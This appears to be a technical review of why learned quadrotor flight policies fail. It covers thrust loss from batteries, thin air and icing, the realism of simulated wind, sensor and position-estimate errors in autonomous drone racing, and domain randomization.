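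A drone with a centred load needs equal thrust from all four rotors to stay level without turning, so the weakest rotor limits how much thrust the other three can use. A 20% loss of thrust from one propeller therefore lowers the drone's usable maximum thrust by 20%, from 30.6 to 24.4 newtons. Zhang and colleagues point out that setting a rotor's thrust factor to zero does not fully describe a complete rotor failure, because the drone also loses control of its yaw and its drag becomes asymmetric.

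A falling battery voltage weakens all four rotors. A motor's top speed is roughly proportional to its voltage, and thrust grows with the square of rotor speed, so a 20% drop in voltage removes about 36% of the maximum thrust. Commands below the maximum also produce less thrust, unless the drone measures its rotor speeds and corrects them.

Most small commercial drones don't provide direct measurements of rotor speed, according to *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (2026). To work around this, the project mounted a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research quadrotor, on a thrust stand, held each motor command for one second, and logged the command, supply voltage, rotor speed and thrust 50 times a second. Models built from these data estimate rotor speed and thrust in free flight.

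Measuring wind from a drone's motion requires separating the force of the air from the thrust of the rotors. Without a model of that thrust, a weak battery could be mistaken for a downdraft, since both reduce the drone's upward acceleration. A policy that receives only motion data has the same difficulty. It may be able to correct for either by adding thrust, but only the weak battery lowers the maximum thrust available later.

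### Air density and temperature

Thrust is proportional to air density, so the thrust coefficient falls at altitude and in warm air. Scanavino, Avi and colleagues (2021), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Performance in a Climate-Controlled Laboratory*, measured this effect on a 15-inch propeller and a complete quadrotor in a climate chamber. They tested 25 combinations of temperature (−40 to +40 °C) and pressure (equivalent to altitudes from sea level to 6,000 m).

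At 20 °C, the air at 6,000 m has 46% of its sea-level density. By the thrust formula, a rotor should need 47% more speed there to produce the same thrust. Scanavino and colleagues measured an increase of up to 50%. The throttle rose from 66% at sea level to nearly 100%, which left the motor with almost no reserve. Mechanical power rose by 60%.

The rotors also responded more slowly. When the team cut the throttle, thinner air slowed the propellers less because it gave less resistance. In their formula, the time constant is inversely proportional to air density, so a rotor starting from the same speed would take more than twice as long to slow down at 6,000 m. Motors that brake actively should be less affected. On a drone without active braking, a policy trained with a fixed motor delay would reduce thrust too late.

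At the same pressure, air is about 26% denser at −40 °C than at 20 °C, so each turn of the propeller produces more thrust. However, the motor was less efficient in the cold. The rotors in the tests ran on a bench power supply, so the measurements leave out any loss of battery performance, which could easily outweigh the gain in thrust.

### Rain and ice

Ice can reduce thrust more in a minute than any of the other changes. It roughens and reshapes the blades, which lowers their thrust and raises the torque needed to turn them. *UAV Icing Trials* tested single propellers in a 10 m/s airflow sprayed with supercooled droplets. At −2 °C, the droplets ran along the blade before freezing into glaze ice, while at −12 °C they froze on contact into rime ice.

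| Propeller | Glaze ice (−2 °C) | Rime ice (−12 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch | Up to 67% of thrust lost | Up to 53% lost |
| 15-inch | All thrust lost at one point | 50% lost by the end |

The motor command stayed constant in these tests, but ice on the speed sensor's lens made its readings unreliable. The measured losses therefore include any drop in rotor speed as well as the lower thrust coefficient. As a rough estimate, a 67% loss on every rotor would cut the example drone's maximum thrust to about 10.1 newtons. This is enough to hover in still air, but not in a 12 m/s wind, which requires 10.5 newtons.

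Müller, Villeneuve and Hann (2026), in *UAV Icing*, tested a 0.53 m propeller for a fixed-wing drone in a 25 m/s airflow. They kept the rotor speed constant, so the thrust losses come from the blades alone. After one minute, thrust had fallen by 25% with droplets of 20 micrometres, by 100% with 40, and by 120% with 60, when the propeller was producing drag. The losses were worst at −5 °C, the warmest temperature they tried. These percentages do not apply directly to a hovering quadrotor, whose blades meet the air differently, but they show that icing can cause anything from a modest loss of thrust to complete failure.

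Thrust can also return suddenly when ice breaks off a propeller, as it did in the trials by David Du Mutel de Pierrepont Franzetti and colleagues, where the smaller, faster propellers shed ice more often. On a quadrotor, one rotor could regain most of its thrust while the other three stay iced, and the drone would start to roll. A policy that had slowly adjusted to the ice would then overcorrect. An iced drone can also reach its power limit before its thrust limit. Rime ice roughly doubled the electrical power needed in these trials, and Müller and Hann (2024) warn that a drone may lose height and stability if it needs more power than its powertrain can deliver.

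Measurements in rain are scarcer. *On the Performance Degradation of UAV Propellers Under Rainfall and Icing* describes flights of an instrumented drone through thunderstorms and matching tests in a rain and ice tunnel at Iowa State University. It attributes a loss of propeller performance to both rain and icing. Simulations suggest that heavy rain disturbs a small quadrotor less than a downdraft or a strong horizontal gust does.

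### When no controller could succeed

The example drone can cope with each of the milder changes alone. The table adds them one at a time. Its values are calculated on the assumption that drag and thrust both fall in proportion to air density and that thin air does not change the top rotor speed.

| Conditions | Thrust needed to hover | Maximum thrust | Share used | Spare thrust per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
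| Still air | 7.4 N | 30.6 N | 24% | 31 N |
| 12 m/s wind | 10.5 N | 30.6 N | 34% | 27 N |
| …and a 0.5 kg payload | 14.3 N | 30.6 N | 47% | 13 N |
| …and top rotor speed down 20% | 14.3 N | 19.6 N | 73% | 4.2 N |
| …and air at 3,000 m, 20 °C | 13.3 N | 13.5 N | 98% | 0.2 N |

The last column shows how much the drone can still accelerate, in m/s². The payload alone halves this, because the drone has less spare thrust and more mass to move.

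In the last row, a steady wind of 14 m/s would require 13.6 newtons, slightly more than the rotors can produce. No policy could then keep the drone from sinking or drifting downwind. In practice the drone would have trouble at lower wind speeds, because it rolls and pitches by speeding up some rotors, and at 98% of maximum thrust they can barely speed up. The controller can still rotate the drone by slowing the other rotors, but the drone then loses height. An adaptive controller such as Neural-Fly, which has flown in a wind tunnel, can correct for an unexpected force but cannot raise the rotors' maximum thrust.

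Comparing the thrust and torque the drone needed with what its rotors could supply helps diagnose a crash. If it needed more of either than the rotors could supply, the drone or the flight plan has to change. If the rotors had plenty of both to spare, the fault lies in the policy, the state estimate or the delays between them, and better training may help. The comparison has to use the thrust available at the time of the crash, given the condition of the battery and propellers, rather than the figure on the data sheet.

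Another useful check is to fly a second controller on the same drone in the same conditions. Al Tasim and Sun did this in simulation with a 2.59 kg drone. In winds of 13 to 15 m/s, stronger than those in training, their conventional controller failed catastrophically, while a learned controller that added corrections to the conventional one kept flying with somewhat larger errors. By their drag formula, hovering in a steady 20 m/s wind would require a tilt of only about 20 degrees, so the conventional controller evidently failed well short of the drone's physical limit.

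### How realistic the training wind needs to be

Researchers often suspect that policies fail in wind because the wind in their simulators was too simple. Standard turbulence models produce random fluctuations without the vortices and sharp fronts of real air, so a policy might fail when it first meets them. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, tested this by training policies in five kinds of simulated wind and flying each policy in all five:

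1. Still air.
2. Discrete gusts, in which the wind rises smoothly to a peak and falls again. Over a gust of length d, the speed at distance s is (w_max / 2)(1 − cos(2πs/d)).
3. Statistical turbulence, which has a realistic mix of slow and fast fluctuations but no organized structures.
4. The same turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts.
5. Large-eddy simulation, which calculates the larger swirls of air from the equations of fluid flow and approximates the smaller ones.

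The gusts required almost no computation, whereas the large-eddy simulation took about 20 hours on 16 processor threads to produce ten minutes of usable wind. Huang matched the wind models in average speed and turbulence intensity, so they differed mainly in structure.

In the main test, a simulated 0.83 kg racing drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 4.17 had to hover at a height of 1 m. The policies set the rotor speeds directly and received no measurement of the wind. Huang trained five policies in each kind of wind and flew each one ten times per test, so each percentage below is based on 50 flights. The wind averaged 8 m/s in the windy tests.

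| Trained in | Still air | Gusts | Turbulence | Vortices and fronts | Large-eddy simulation | Crashes in 250 flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still air | 6% | 6% | 8% | 6% | 10% | 18 |
| Gusts | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4 |
| Turbulence | 8% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 14% | 22 |
| Vortices and fronts | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Large-eddy simulation | 4% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 5 |
| Geometric controller (no training) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
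| PID controller (no training) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 200 |

The learned policies' average position error was between 0.29 and 0.33 m in every combination of training and test wind. Policies did no better in the wind they had trained in than in other winds. Even those trained in still air crashed in only 10% of flights through the most realistic wind.

Training with discrete gusts seems to have worked about as well as training with winds that take more computation to simulate. Huang concludes that gusts were best, with the lowest crash rate in every test, but the crash rates do not quite support that. Policies trained with vortices and fronts matched the gust-trained ones in the gust test and had only one fewer crash in 50 in each of three other tests.

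Policies trained in statistical turbulence, the usual choice in this field, crashed the most. They also crashed in 8% of flights in still air, so wind can't have been the main cause. With only five policies per group, one or two badly trained ones could account for much of the difference.

The geometric controller, which Huang tuned once in still air, never crashed, and its error in the four windy tests was about half that of the learned policies (0.14 to 0.16 m). The PID controller used settings from a 27-gram drone and typically lost control of the racing drone within 0.2 seconds of take-off, so its failures are weak evidence about PID control in general.

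Huang also varied the wind from 0 to 12 m/s. In statistical turbulence, no group of policies crashed in more than 14% of flights at any wind speed. At 12 m/s, the crash rate was at most 12% across all the test winds. The paper gives the strongest average training wind as 8 m/s in one place and 12 m/s in another, so it is unclear how far these tests went beyond the training range.

### What set the limit

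The racing drone was a weak test of whether realistic wind matters, because the wind hardly disturbed it. By Huang's figures, an 8 m/s wind accelerated the drone at only 0.5 m/s², which it could cancel by tilting 3 degrees. None of the learned policies reached maximum thrust in any of their 6,750 flights. Wind that disturbs the drone this little may be easy to handle whatever its structure.

The conclusion that control authority was the limiting factor therefore rests on a second set of simulations, with a 27-gram drone and a thrust-to-weight ratio of 2.25. An 8 m/s wind accelerated this drone at about 8 m/s², so it had to tilt nearly 40 degrees to hover. In statistical turbulence at that wind speed, the learned policies' crash rates ranged from 36% for those trained in still air to 58% for those trained with vortices and fronts. More realistic training wind again did not help. The still-air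 group's lead is hard to reconcile with the claim that gust training also ranked first on this drone.

Every controller failed on the small drone in 12 m/s wind, which is consistent with a physical limit because the drone's top speed is 8.3 m/s. The drone would also have to tilt at least 50 degrees, close to the 60 degrees that counted as a crash in the test.

At 8 m/s, the geometric controller crashed in at most 10% of flights in the same turbulence as the learned policies. The drone evidently had enough control authority to stay in the air, so the policies themselves caused most of their crashes at that speed.

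The study took place entirely in simulation, and the drones only hovered. The simulator also left out much of the realism it was meant to test. It applied the wind as a single drag force at the drone's centre of mass, so a gust could not twist the drone or change the thrust of one rotor. The large-eddy simulation had a grid spacing of 0.78 m, while the racing drone was 0.22 m wide, so it could not represent gusts that hit only one side of the drone.

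These results still help correct the common claim. They give no reason to spend days simulating realistic airflow for a powerful drone hovering in moderate wind. Huang recommends improving the models of the motors and sensors instead, although the study did not test whether that would help more. It also did not test fast flight, in which a drone crosses gusts within a fraction of a second and may already be using most of its thrust to turn.

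## How sensor and position-estimate errors cause crashes

A policy can control a drone well and still fly it to the wrong place if the state estimate is wrong. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* reports 18 trials in which a learned policy flew around pillars to a goal. According to the drone's estimate, it stopped within 1 m of the goal every time, but the average distance measured with a tape was 2.27 m. The drone estimated its position with visual-inertial odometry (VIO), which combines camera and inertial measurements and which Swift also uses. This estimate drifted by up to 3 m. In six more trials with satellite positioning, the average distance fell to 0.81 m, so errors in the VIO estimate probably caused most of the miss.

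All 18 flights succeeded, as measured by the drone itself. The policy detected the pillars in depth images, so it did not need an accurate position to avoid them. Racing drones usually do need one, because they use it to aim at the gates. In the April 2025 competition that MonoRace won, the gate openings were 1.5 m wide and the drones' frames about 30 cm, which left roughly 60 cm on each side. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a conventional system that came third in that competition's time trial. Over eight flights on three tracks, its average position error was 1.04 m with VIO alone and 0.56 m after the system used gate sightings to correct the estimate. On the longest track, the uncorrected estimate drifted by several metres, which would have caused a crash.

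### From a bad measurement to a wrong position

Between camera images, a drone estimates its motion by adding up measured accelerations. If the measurement is wrong by e for a time t, the velocity estimate will be wrong by et and the position estimate by et²/2. An error of 20 m/s² that lasts a tenth of a second shifts the position estimate by only 10 cm but leaves the velocity estimate wrong by 2 m/s. Half a second later, the position estimate is wrong by 1.1 m, even if the accelerometer has been accurate since.

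The camera has to correct this. In one dimension, a Kalman filter combines the two sources as follows:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance the filter assigns to its prediction and R is the variance of the camera measurement. If they are equal, the estimate moves halfway towards the measurement. If P is much too small, the estimate barely moves.

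MonoRace's filter also discards any camera position that is too far from its prediction. The limit is 4N times the filter's assumed position error (the square root of the total position variance), where N is the number of gate corners in view. With four corners and an assumed error of 5 cm, the limit is 80 cm. If a bad accelerometer reading moves the estimate by 1.1 m while the assumed error stays at 5 cm, the filter rejects the camera's correct position as an outlier until the assumed error has grown enough. Meanwhile, the policy steers by the wrong position and can hit the gate, because it has only about 60 cm of margin.

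Camera measurements can be wrong, often because of lighting or motion blur. A camera turning at 500 degrees per second sweeps through half a degree during a 1-millisecond exposure and 5 degrees during a 10-millisecond one. A shorter exposure reduces blur but darkens the image. Azhari and colleagues shortened their exposure to help the VIO, and the darker images made their gate detector worse. The detector was also unreliable at first in the competition hall, which looked very different from their training tracks, so they had to add new images on site. Too much light in the room could also make Swift fail.

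Image delay also causes position errors, because an image shows where the drone was when the camera took it. At MonoRace's top speed of 28 m/s, a drone travels 48 cm in 17 milliseconds. Bahnam and colleagues use each image to correct the position estimate for the moment of capture, then replay the inertial measurements that followed. In a simulation with a 17-millisecond image delay, this reduced the position error to 10.3 cm, from 28.9 cm when each image was treated as current.

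A sudden correction to the position estimate can cause a crash, even if it is in the right direction, because the controller reacts as if the drone had suddenly moved. Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) report in *On Your Own* that such jumps led to instability and crashes in their racing system, which uses model predictive control. They added a second filter that blends the corrected position with inertial readings 500 times a second. The drone then averaged 4.65 seconds a lap over six laps with onboard sensing, and 4.44 seconds over 21 laps with motion capture, without crashing. On this track, the remaining estimation error increased lap times by about 5%.

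### Accelerometers pushed past 16 g

MonoRace's drones could produce up to 7 g of thrust, well within their accelerometers' 16 g range, but structural vibration and sensor noise pushed the readings past that limit. Saturated sensors gave inconsistent and sometimes extremely wrong readings instead of staying at 16 g, which made the fault harder to detect. The Kalman filter diverged, and the drone almost always crashed. This happened mainly in the split-S, where the drone flies through an upper gate and dives back through the one below, and in a fast turn after the first gate on the second lap.

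Bahnam and colleagues fixed this with the drone model from their training simulator. During flight, the software compares the measured acceleration with the model's prediction, after smoothing both identically so that their delays match. If the two differ by more than 22 m/s², the Kalman filter uses the predicted acceleration on all three axes. It also raises its uncertainty about position and attitude, which gives the camera more weight and makes the filter less likely to reject a correct position.

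The policy that won the time trial flew four times without this fix and crashed twice, both times because of saturation. With the fix, it completed all three of its flights. This is a small sample, but the team also ran the corrected filter on the logs of the failed flights. Unlike the original filter, it reproduced the drone's path into the gate.

The fix depends on the model matching the drone. If the model predicted an acceleration of 7 g but the real thrust were a third lower than modelled, the two accelerations would differ by 23 m/s². The filter would then replace correct readings with wrong predictions. The filter also doesn't remove accelerometer errors below the threshold, so the camera still has to correct them.

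### Corrupted images

MonoRace used a drone built by the competition organizers. Long cables connected its camera, and they bent under high thrust. The cables sometimes touched other hardware, such as the solid-state drive, and picked up electromagnetic interference. This put purple bars across the images, shifted some parts vertically, and sometimes left rows from an earlier image at the top. Over ten recorded flights, the interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images.

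Two of the flights crashed. In one, the camera failed completely. In the other, with 75% of its images corrupted, the drone flew more than 25 m without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next. A drone flying at 20 m/s covers 25 m in 1.25 seconds, which is long enough for a velocity error of 0.5 m/s to shift the position estimate by about 60 cm, the entire margin at the gate.

Another flight completed both laps with half its images corrupted. Bahnam and colleagues attribute this tolerance to several layers of checks:

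1. A neural network marks the pixels that belong to gates. It finds no gates in the corrupted parts of an image.
2. The software finds possible gate corners in the marked pixels and matches them to the positions where the current estimate predicts corners. A candidate must lie within 100 pixels of its predicted position.
3. An algorithm called RANSAC repeatedly fits a shift, rotation and change of scale to a few randomly chosen matches. It keeps the fit that agrees with the most corners and discards the corners that disagree.
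4. The Kalman filter rejects the resulting position if it is too far from the prediction.

These checks let the filter use the occasional good image without accepting the bad ones. The corner matching and the filter's final test both rely on the current estimate, so they work well when the estimate is roughly right and the image is wrong. After a long gap, however, the estimate may be further off than the image, and the checks can then reject good data. The organizers' hardware problem was later solved, which removed the cause.

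### A camera that shifts after an impact

MonoRace's camera sat on a flexible plastic mount, so its angle often changed after a crash or repair. If the angle used by the software is off by 2 degrees, a gate 10 m away appears about 35 cm from its true position, and this error, like drift, does not average out.

The competition hall had no motion capture or equipment for very precise calibration, so Bahnam and colleagues calibrated the camera angles using the gates, whose size and approximate positions they knew. After a crash or repair, they flew the track with one of their safer policies. Software then used the estimated flight path and an assumed set of camera angles to draw where the gates should have appeared in each image, and compared this with the gate pixels the network had found. It scored each set of angles by intersection over union, the area where the two shapes overlap divided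 by the total area they cover. An optimizer tried about 40 sets and chose the one with the best average score.

On real flight data, the team started with each angle 2 degrees away from a conventional calibration. The optimizer raised the score from 0.64 to 0.78. Two of the angles then matched the conventional calibration, and the third differed by 0.6 degrees. In ten simulated flights with random starting errors of up to 2 degrees, the average errors after optimization were 0.14 degrees in pitch, 0.49 in roll and 0.71 in yaw. The yaw error, the largest of the three, would shift the apparent position of a gate 10 m away by about 12 cm.

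This method corrects the camera angle for the next flight. If the drone brushes a gate and the camera mount moves, the angle stays wrong until the drone lands. The method also works only if the drone can complete a reasonably safe flight with the wrong angle, which may not be possible after a hard impact.

### Why the simulator did not predict the crashes

Bahnam and colleagues flew each of their policies 100 times in a simulator with varied physics. Average simulated lap times were close to the real ones, but crash rates were less predictive because the simulator did not accurately model errors in vision-based estimation. Lap times depend mainly on thrust, drag and delay, which the simulator includes, and are measured only on flights that finish, while a crash may result from one second of bad sensing.

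A simulation can also match a policy's real success rate without reproducing the causes of its failures. All the policies succeeded in about 90% of their simulated flights, and the most reliable one succeeded in 88% of 43 real flights. The simulated failures must have come from the drone's motion, whereas most of this policy's real failures came from development or hardware problems.

Sensor faults are hard to simulate partly because they come in bursts. At 20 m/s and 90 images a second, MonoRace's camera takes about 110 images over 25 m. If each image had an independent 75% chance of being corrupted, the odds of 110 corrupted images in a row would be less than one in a trillion. But the interference and the accelerometer saturation both occurred during hard manoeuvres, when an accurate estimate mattered most. A simulator that corrupts images at random could match the average corruption rate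 and still almost never produce a gap like the one that led to the crash.

Designers can add these bursts only after they discover that a bending cable interferes with the camera.

### A carefully simulated sensor that still differed

*Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* illustrates how hard it is to simulate sensors, even when designers concentrate on it. The policy takes a drone from any position on the ground, including upside down, to a stable hover. It uses inertial measurements, the distance to the ground and the output of an optical-flow sensor (a small downward-facing camera that measures how fast the ground appears to move), without an explicit state estimate.

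The expected optical flow is

f = Ω + v / d

where Ω is the drone's rotation rate, v its sideways velocity and d its distance from the ground. At 1 m/s, the velocity term is 1 radian per second from a height of 1 m, but 5 from a height of 20 cm. If successive images no longer overlap enough, the sensor cannot measure the motion, and this is most likely during a fast take-off close to the ground.

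The team calibrated the simulated sensor with real data and delayed its output by 0.02 seconds. The sensor returned zero when the flow was too fast and dropped readings more often as the flow increased. The team also added noise that grew with rotation and with proximity to the ground.

| Measure | Simulation | Real drone, no added disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | 1.26 s | 1.29 s |
| Command variation (lower is smoother) | 0.26 | 0.27 |
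| Largest sideways drift | 0.35 m | 0.53 m |

The simulated figures come from 5,000 episodes and the real ones from ten successful flights. Drift differs by far the most between the two. The team attributes this mainly to the optical-flow sensor, whose readings can become highly unreliable in some real conditions. Such sensors are known to work poorly in low light and over surfaces with little texture.

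The sensor is probably not the only cause, though. With a simpler inner controller and the same sensor, drift rose from 0.43 m in simulation to 1.12 m in reality, so errors in the modelled physics seem to increase drift too. In tests with wind or an added payload, the main version of the system drifted about 0.85 m and recovered in eight of ten trials in each condition.

### Policies that fly from images

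A separate estimator reduces the camera images to a few numbers, and the policy usually treats those numbers as exact. An alternative is to train the policy on images so that it learns to handle imperfect images. *SkyDreamer* (2025) flew the same type of drone as MonoRace this way. Its inputs are a 64 × 64 black-and-white mask of the gates, the drone's rotation rates and rotor speeds, and a map of the upcoming gates. It outputs motor commands directly and uses no accelerometer, so accelerometer saturation cannot affect it.

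SkyDreamer still estimates the drone's state, but does so inside the network. Its world model, a recurrent network that predicts how the flight will develop, learns in simulation to estimate the drone's position, velocity, physical properties and camera angles from recent observations. Engineers can read these estimates during a flight. In simulation, the position estimates typically varied by 10 to 15 cm and the camera angle estimates by about 1 degree.

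| Problem | MonoRace | SkyDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated accelerometer | Uses a model's predictions instead | Has no accelerometer input |
| Shifted camera | Recalibrates after a flight | Estimates the angles during flight |
| Bad gate detections | Rejects those that disagree with the estimate | Trains on imperfect masks |
| Remaining weakness | Policy expects a perfect estimate | False gates, and estimates that jump or drift |

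On three small-track setups, the real drone completed 75 laps without a crash. During one flight, the maximum rotor speed fell by about 30% as the battery weakened, to below the training range. The network detected the change and adjusted its path, and the drone finished all five laps. The total excludes a sixteenth flight, which the team aborted because the network's position estimate never registered that the drone had passed a gate. The team then relaxed the threshold. A policy that flies from images can therefore still fail because of an incorrect position estimate.

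On a larger and more poorly lit track, five of six flights succeeded, and the drone touched a gate in three of them. The sixth flight ended in a crash. It used a different drone, whose camera angles were outside the training range. This is only one crash, but it suggests that learning to estimate the camera angles removes the need for calibration only within the range of angles used in training.

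Of the 75 laps, 25 were flown in poor light, with dark gates next to machinery that looked like gates. The team trained another network on about 4,000 unpaired real and simulated masks to make the simulated ones look more like the flawed real ones. This let SkyDreamer fly with rounded and misaligned masks, but the team still had to cover part of the background that the gate detector kept mistaking for a gate. The separate gate detector remains a weak point because a false gate in the mask can still mislead the policy.

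Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flying in Clutter on Monocular RGB by Learning in 3D Radiance Fields*, removed the gate detector and trained a policy on colour images of obstacles, which they rendered from detailed 3D reconstructions of real scenes. Images from their real camera differed from these in colour, exposure and distortion, so they trained a second network to tell real images from rendered ones while the policy's image encoder learned to make them indistinguishable. This step needed only a few minutes of real video. They report successful flights in varying light.

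The team's policy still receives its velocity and height from a Kalman filter, so errors in those values can affect its commands. To simulate these errors, the team kept 90% of the previous error at each step and added a small new one, so about a third of an error remains after ten steps. This is closer to real drift than independent noise is, but real drift also depends on how the drone moves and what the camera sees.

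*Crazyflow* takes a similar approach with greyscale images. It varies brightness, contrast and camera position, and trains on several reconstructions of the same room to allow for small changes in it, though moving to a different room would be a much larger change.

Changing the sensor can also help. An event camera reports changes in brightness at each pixel, so it works over a much wider range of light than an ordinary camera. In *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), changes in lighting did not affect the policy's performance on a real drone, although the test used one room with a single stationary obstacle. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) tested another event-camera policy in three arenas, where the drone reached its goal in five of five flights, five of six and four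 of six. It succeeded less often in arenas with plants and irregular objects, so a policy that handles changes in lighting may still struggle with new shapes.

Most of these tests changed the lighting, gates or obstacles. But fog hides distant objects, and a raindrop on the lens distorts the same part of every image, so flying well under different lighting is weak evidence that a controller can handle either.

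Crashes can also be harder to diagnose without a separate position estimate. The policy in *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) flies through a moving gap using the positions of the gap's corners in the image. Its success rate fell from 99.3% in the training simulator to 81% in a more realistic one, and two of its real flights failed. In both failures, the gap's movement was within the range seen in successful flights, so unusually difficult motion does not explain them. The results are consistent with errors in the modelled physics, but the team could not rule out perception or the starting conditions as causes. With a separate estimator, engineers can compare the estimated position with motion capture to see whether the estimate or the control was at fault. SkyDreamer's readable internal estimates allow a similar check.

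## Training across randomized simulated conditions

Domain randomization trains a policy on many simulated drones, whereas fitting a simulator to flight data matches it to one drone in one set of conditions. In each episode, the simulator slightly changes properties such as mass, thrust coefficient or motor delay, and the same policy has to fly every variation. The designer doesn't need to know the real drone's exact properties if they fall within the ranges used in training.

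*Deep Drone Racing* (2019), an early use of randomization in drone racing, varied the lighting, viewpoint, background and gate appearance in simulated images. On real tracks, the system flew about as well as one trained on real data. Flight controllers are trained in a similar way, by randomizing the simulated physics.

### Maximizing an average

Let ξ stand for the simulator's parameters and p(ξ) for the distribution from which the designer draws them. Training then searches for the policy π that maximizes

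J(π) = E_ξ∼p [ E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π, ξ ) ]

The inner expectation is the expected reward on one simulated drone, and the outer expectation averages that reward over all the drones in the distribution. In practice, the simulator draws a new ξ at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. A policy that relies on a quirk of one simulated drone scores badly on the others, so training discourages such policies.

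However, a policy can have a high average score and still fail on a few drones. Suppose one policy earns 100 points on every simulated drone, while another earns 105 on 98% of them but crashes and earns nothing on the other 2%. The second averages 102.9, so training to maximize the average selects it. If the real drone resembles one of those 2%, the second policy will crash on nearly every flight.

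*One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 1,000 simulated runs of a racing drone with 5-inch propellers, a policy trained without randomization had an average reward of 99 and crashed 2.0% of the time. With every parameter varied by ±30% during training, the average reward fell to 74 and the crash rate to 0.1%.

Even a large rise in average reward may be weak evidence that the worst flights improved. *GzDRL* (2026) trained simulated quadrotors to balance an inverted pendulum, with and without ±10% variation in mass, inertia and motor response. Over 1,000 varied test episodes, randomization raised the average reward from 440 to 643, but it also raised the standard deviation from 176 to 232. A designer concerned about crashes also needs the crash rate or the reward on the worst few percent of drones.

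### The range is a guess about deployment

The formula doesn't specify how to choose p(ξ). *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* varies thrust, torque and inertia by ±10% and applies a random force of up to a tenth of the drone's weight. For the example drone in Zhang and colleagues' test suite, a 12 m/s wind would exert about ten times that limit. A 20% drop in battery voltage would also reduce thrust by much more than 10%.

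In *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied drag by ±50%, the drone's response to commands by ±20%, and part of the control delay between 4 and 36 milliseconds during training. Their policy then flew a real drone upside down through a moving gate without further training. They did not repeat the flights with a policy trained without randomization, so it is unclear how much the randomization contributed.

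The distribution also determines which changes occur together. Thin air weakens all the rotors, slows their response and reduces drag at the same time. If a simulator draws three parameters independently, all three fall in their worst tenth in only one episode in 1,000, so a policy can do badly in those episodes with almost no effect on its average performance. *RAPTOR* (2025), which trains one policy for a very wide range of quadrotors, draws a few basic properties and derives the rest from them, so that mass, size and inertia vary together as they do on real drones. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that training on implausible combinations can teach a policy to ignore the wrong things.

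### Holding height with unknown thrust

A simple height controller shows what randomization can't do. Suppose the true thrust is k times the commanded thrust, where k might be 0.7 on a drone with a weak battery. The controller commands a thrust per kilogram of

u = g + P e − D v

where e is how far the drone is below its target height, v is its upward speed, and P and D are fixed gains. The drone's vertical acceleration is ku − g. When it stops moving, v and the acceleration are both zero, which gives

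e = (g / P)(1/k − 1)

With P = 10 per second squared, the drone settles 0.42 m below its target when k = 0.7 and 0.23 m above it when k = 1.3.

A more complicated function of height and speed, such as a neural network, can't remove this offset for every k. When the drone is motionless at its target height, the controller's input is the same for every k, so it issues the same command u₀. The thrust balances the drone's weight only if ku₀ = g, which holds for a single value of k. A drone with any other k drifts away from the target.

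Randomization can only produce a compromise between the constant terms that suit different values of k. If k is equally likely to take any value from 0.7 to 1.3, the constant term that minimizes the average squared offset is about 3% above g. This reduces the offset at k = 0.7 from 42 to 39 cm, but a drone with exactly the expected thrust now hovers 3 cm too high.

Raising P to 100 shrinks the worst offset to about 4 cm but makes the drone less tolerant of delay. If the designer chooses D so that the drone with k = 1 returns to its target as fast as possible without overshooting, the drone with k = 1.3 tolerates a delay of about 165 milliseconds at P = 10 but only 52 milliseconds at P = 100. With a longer delay, its oscillations grow. The drone in Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza's comparison of control interfaces had a communication delay of 60 milliseconds.

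The same uncertainty can also make flight slower. Suppose a drone with a nominal maximum thrust of twice its weight is descending at 5 m/s. At k = 1 it can brake at 1 g and stop within 1.3 m, while at k = 0.7 it can brake at only 0.4 g and needs 3.2 m. A controller that receives only height and speed has to brake every drone early enough for one with k = 0.7 to stop. A drone with k = 1 then takes 1.27 seconds to cover the last 3.2 m, instead of the 0.89 seconds it would need if it braked later at 1 g.

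Memory solves both problems. A controller that stores its last command u and the acceleration a that followed can calculate k = (a + g) / u. It can also add up its height errors and keep raising the thrust until they disappear, as the integral part of a PID controller does. Even a network with no internal memory can do something similar if its inputs include its previous command, as Swift's did, because it can add to that command while the drone is too low.

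Real drones have this kind of thrust error. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) attributes steady errors to inaccurate values for mass, thrust coefficient and battery voltage. Its simulator varies gravity between episodes to make the policy adjust thrust based on the drone's measured velocity. For a hovering drone, this is a close substitute for varying k, since a drone with k = 0.7 needs the same hover command as a normal drone in 43% stronger gravity.

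### One policy for two racing drones

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues tested how well a policy without internal memory can handle differences between drones, using two real racing drones with 3-inch and 5-inch propellers. The smaller drone had about half the thrust-to-weight ratio and less than half the pitch acceleration for comparable commands, and its motors spun about 50% faster. The team trained a general policy on parameter ranges that covered both drones, and specialized policies on each drone's measured parameters with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% variation. All the policies commanded the motors directly.

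Each policy used motion capture to fly three 12-second runs through a figure-eight of seven gates as the battery drained from full to nearly empty. The table gives the average number of gates passed per run.

| Training range | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 6 | 59 | 10 |
| ±10% | 46 | 39 | 58 | 46 |
| ±20% | 43 | 35 | 58 | 48 |
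| ±30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 42 |
| General | 42 | 31 | 53 | 46 |

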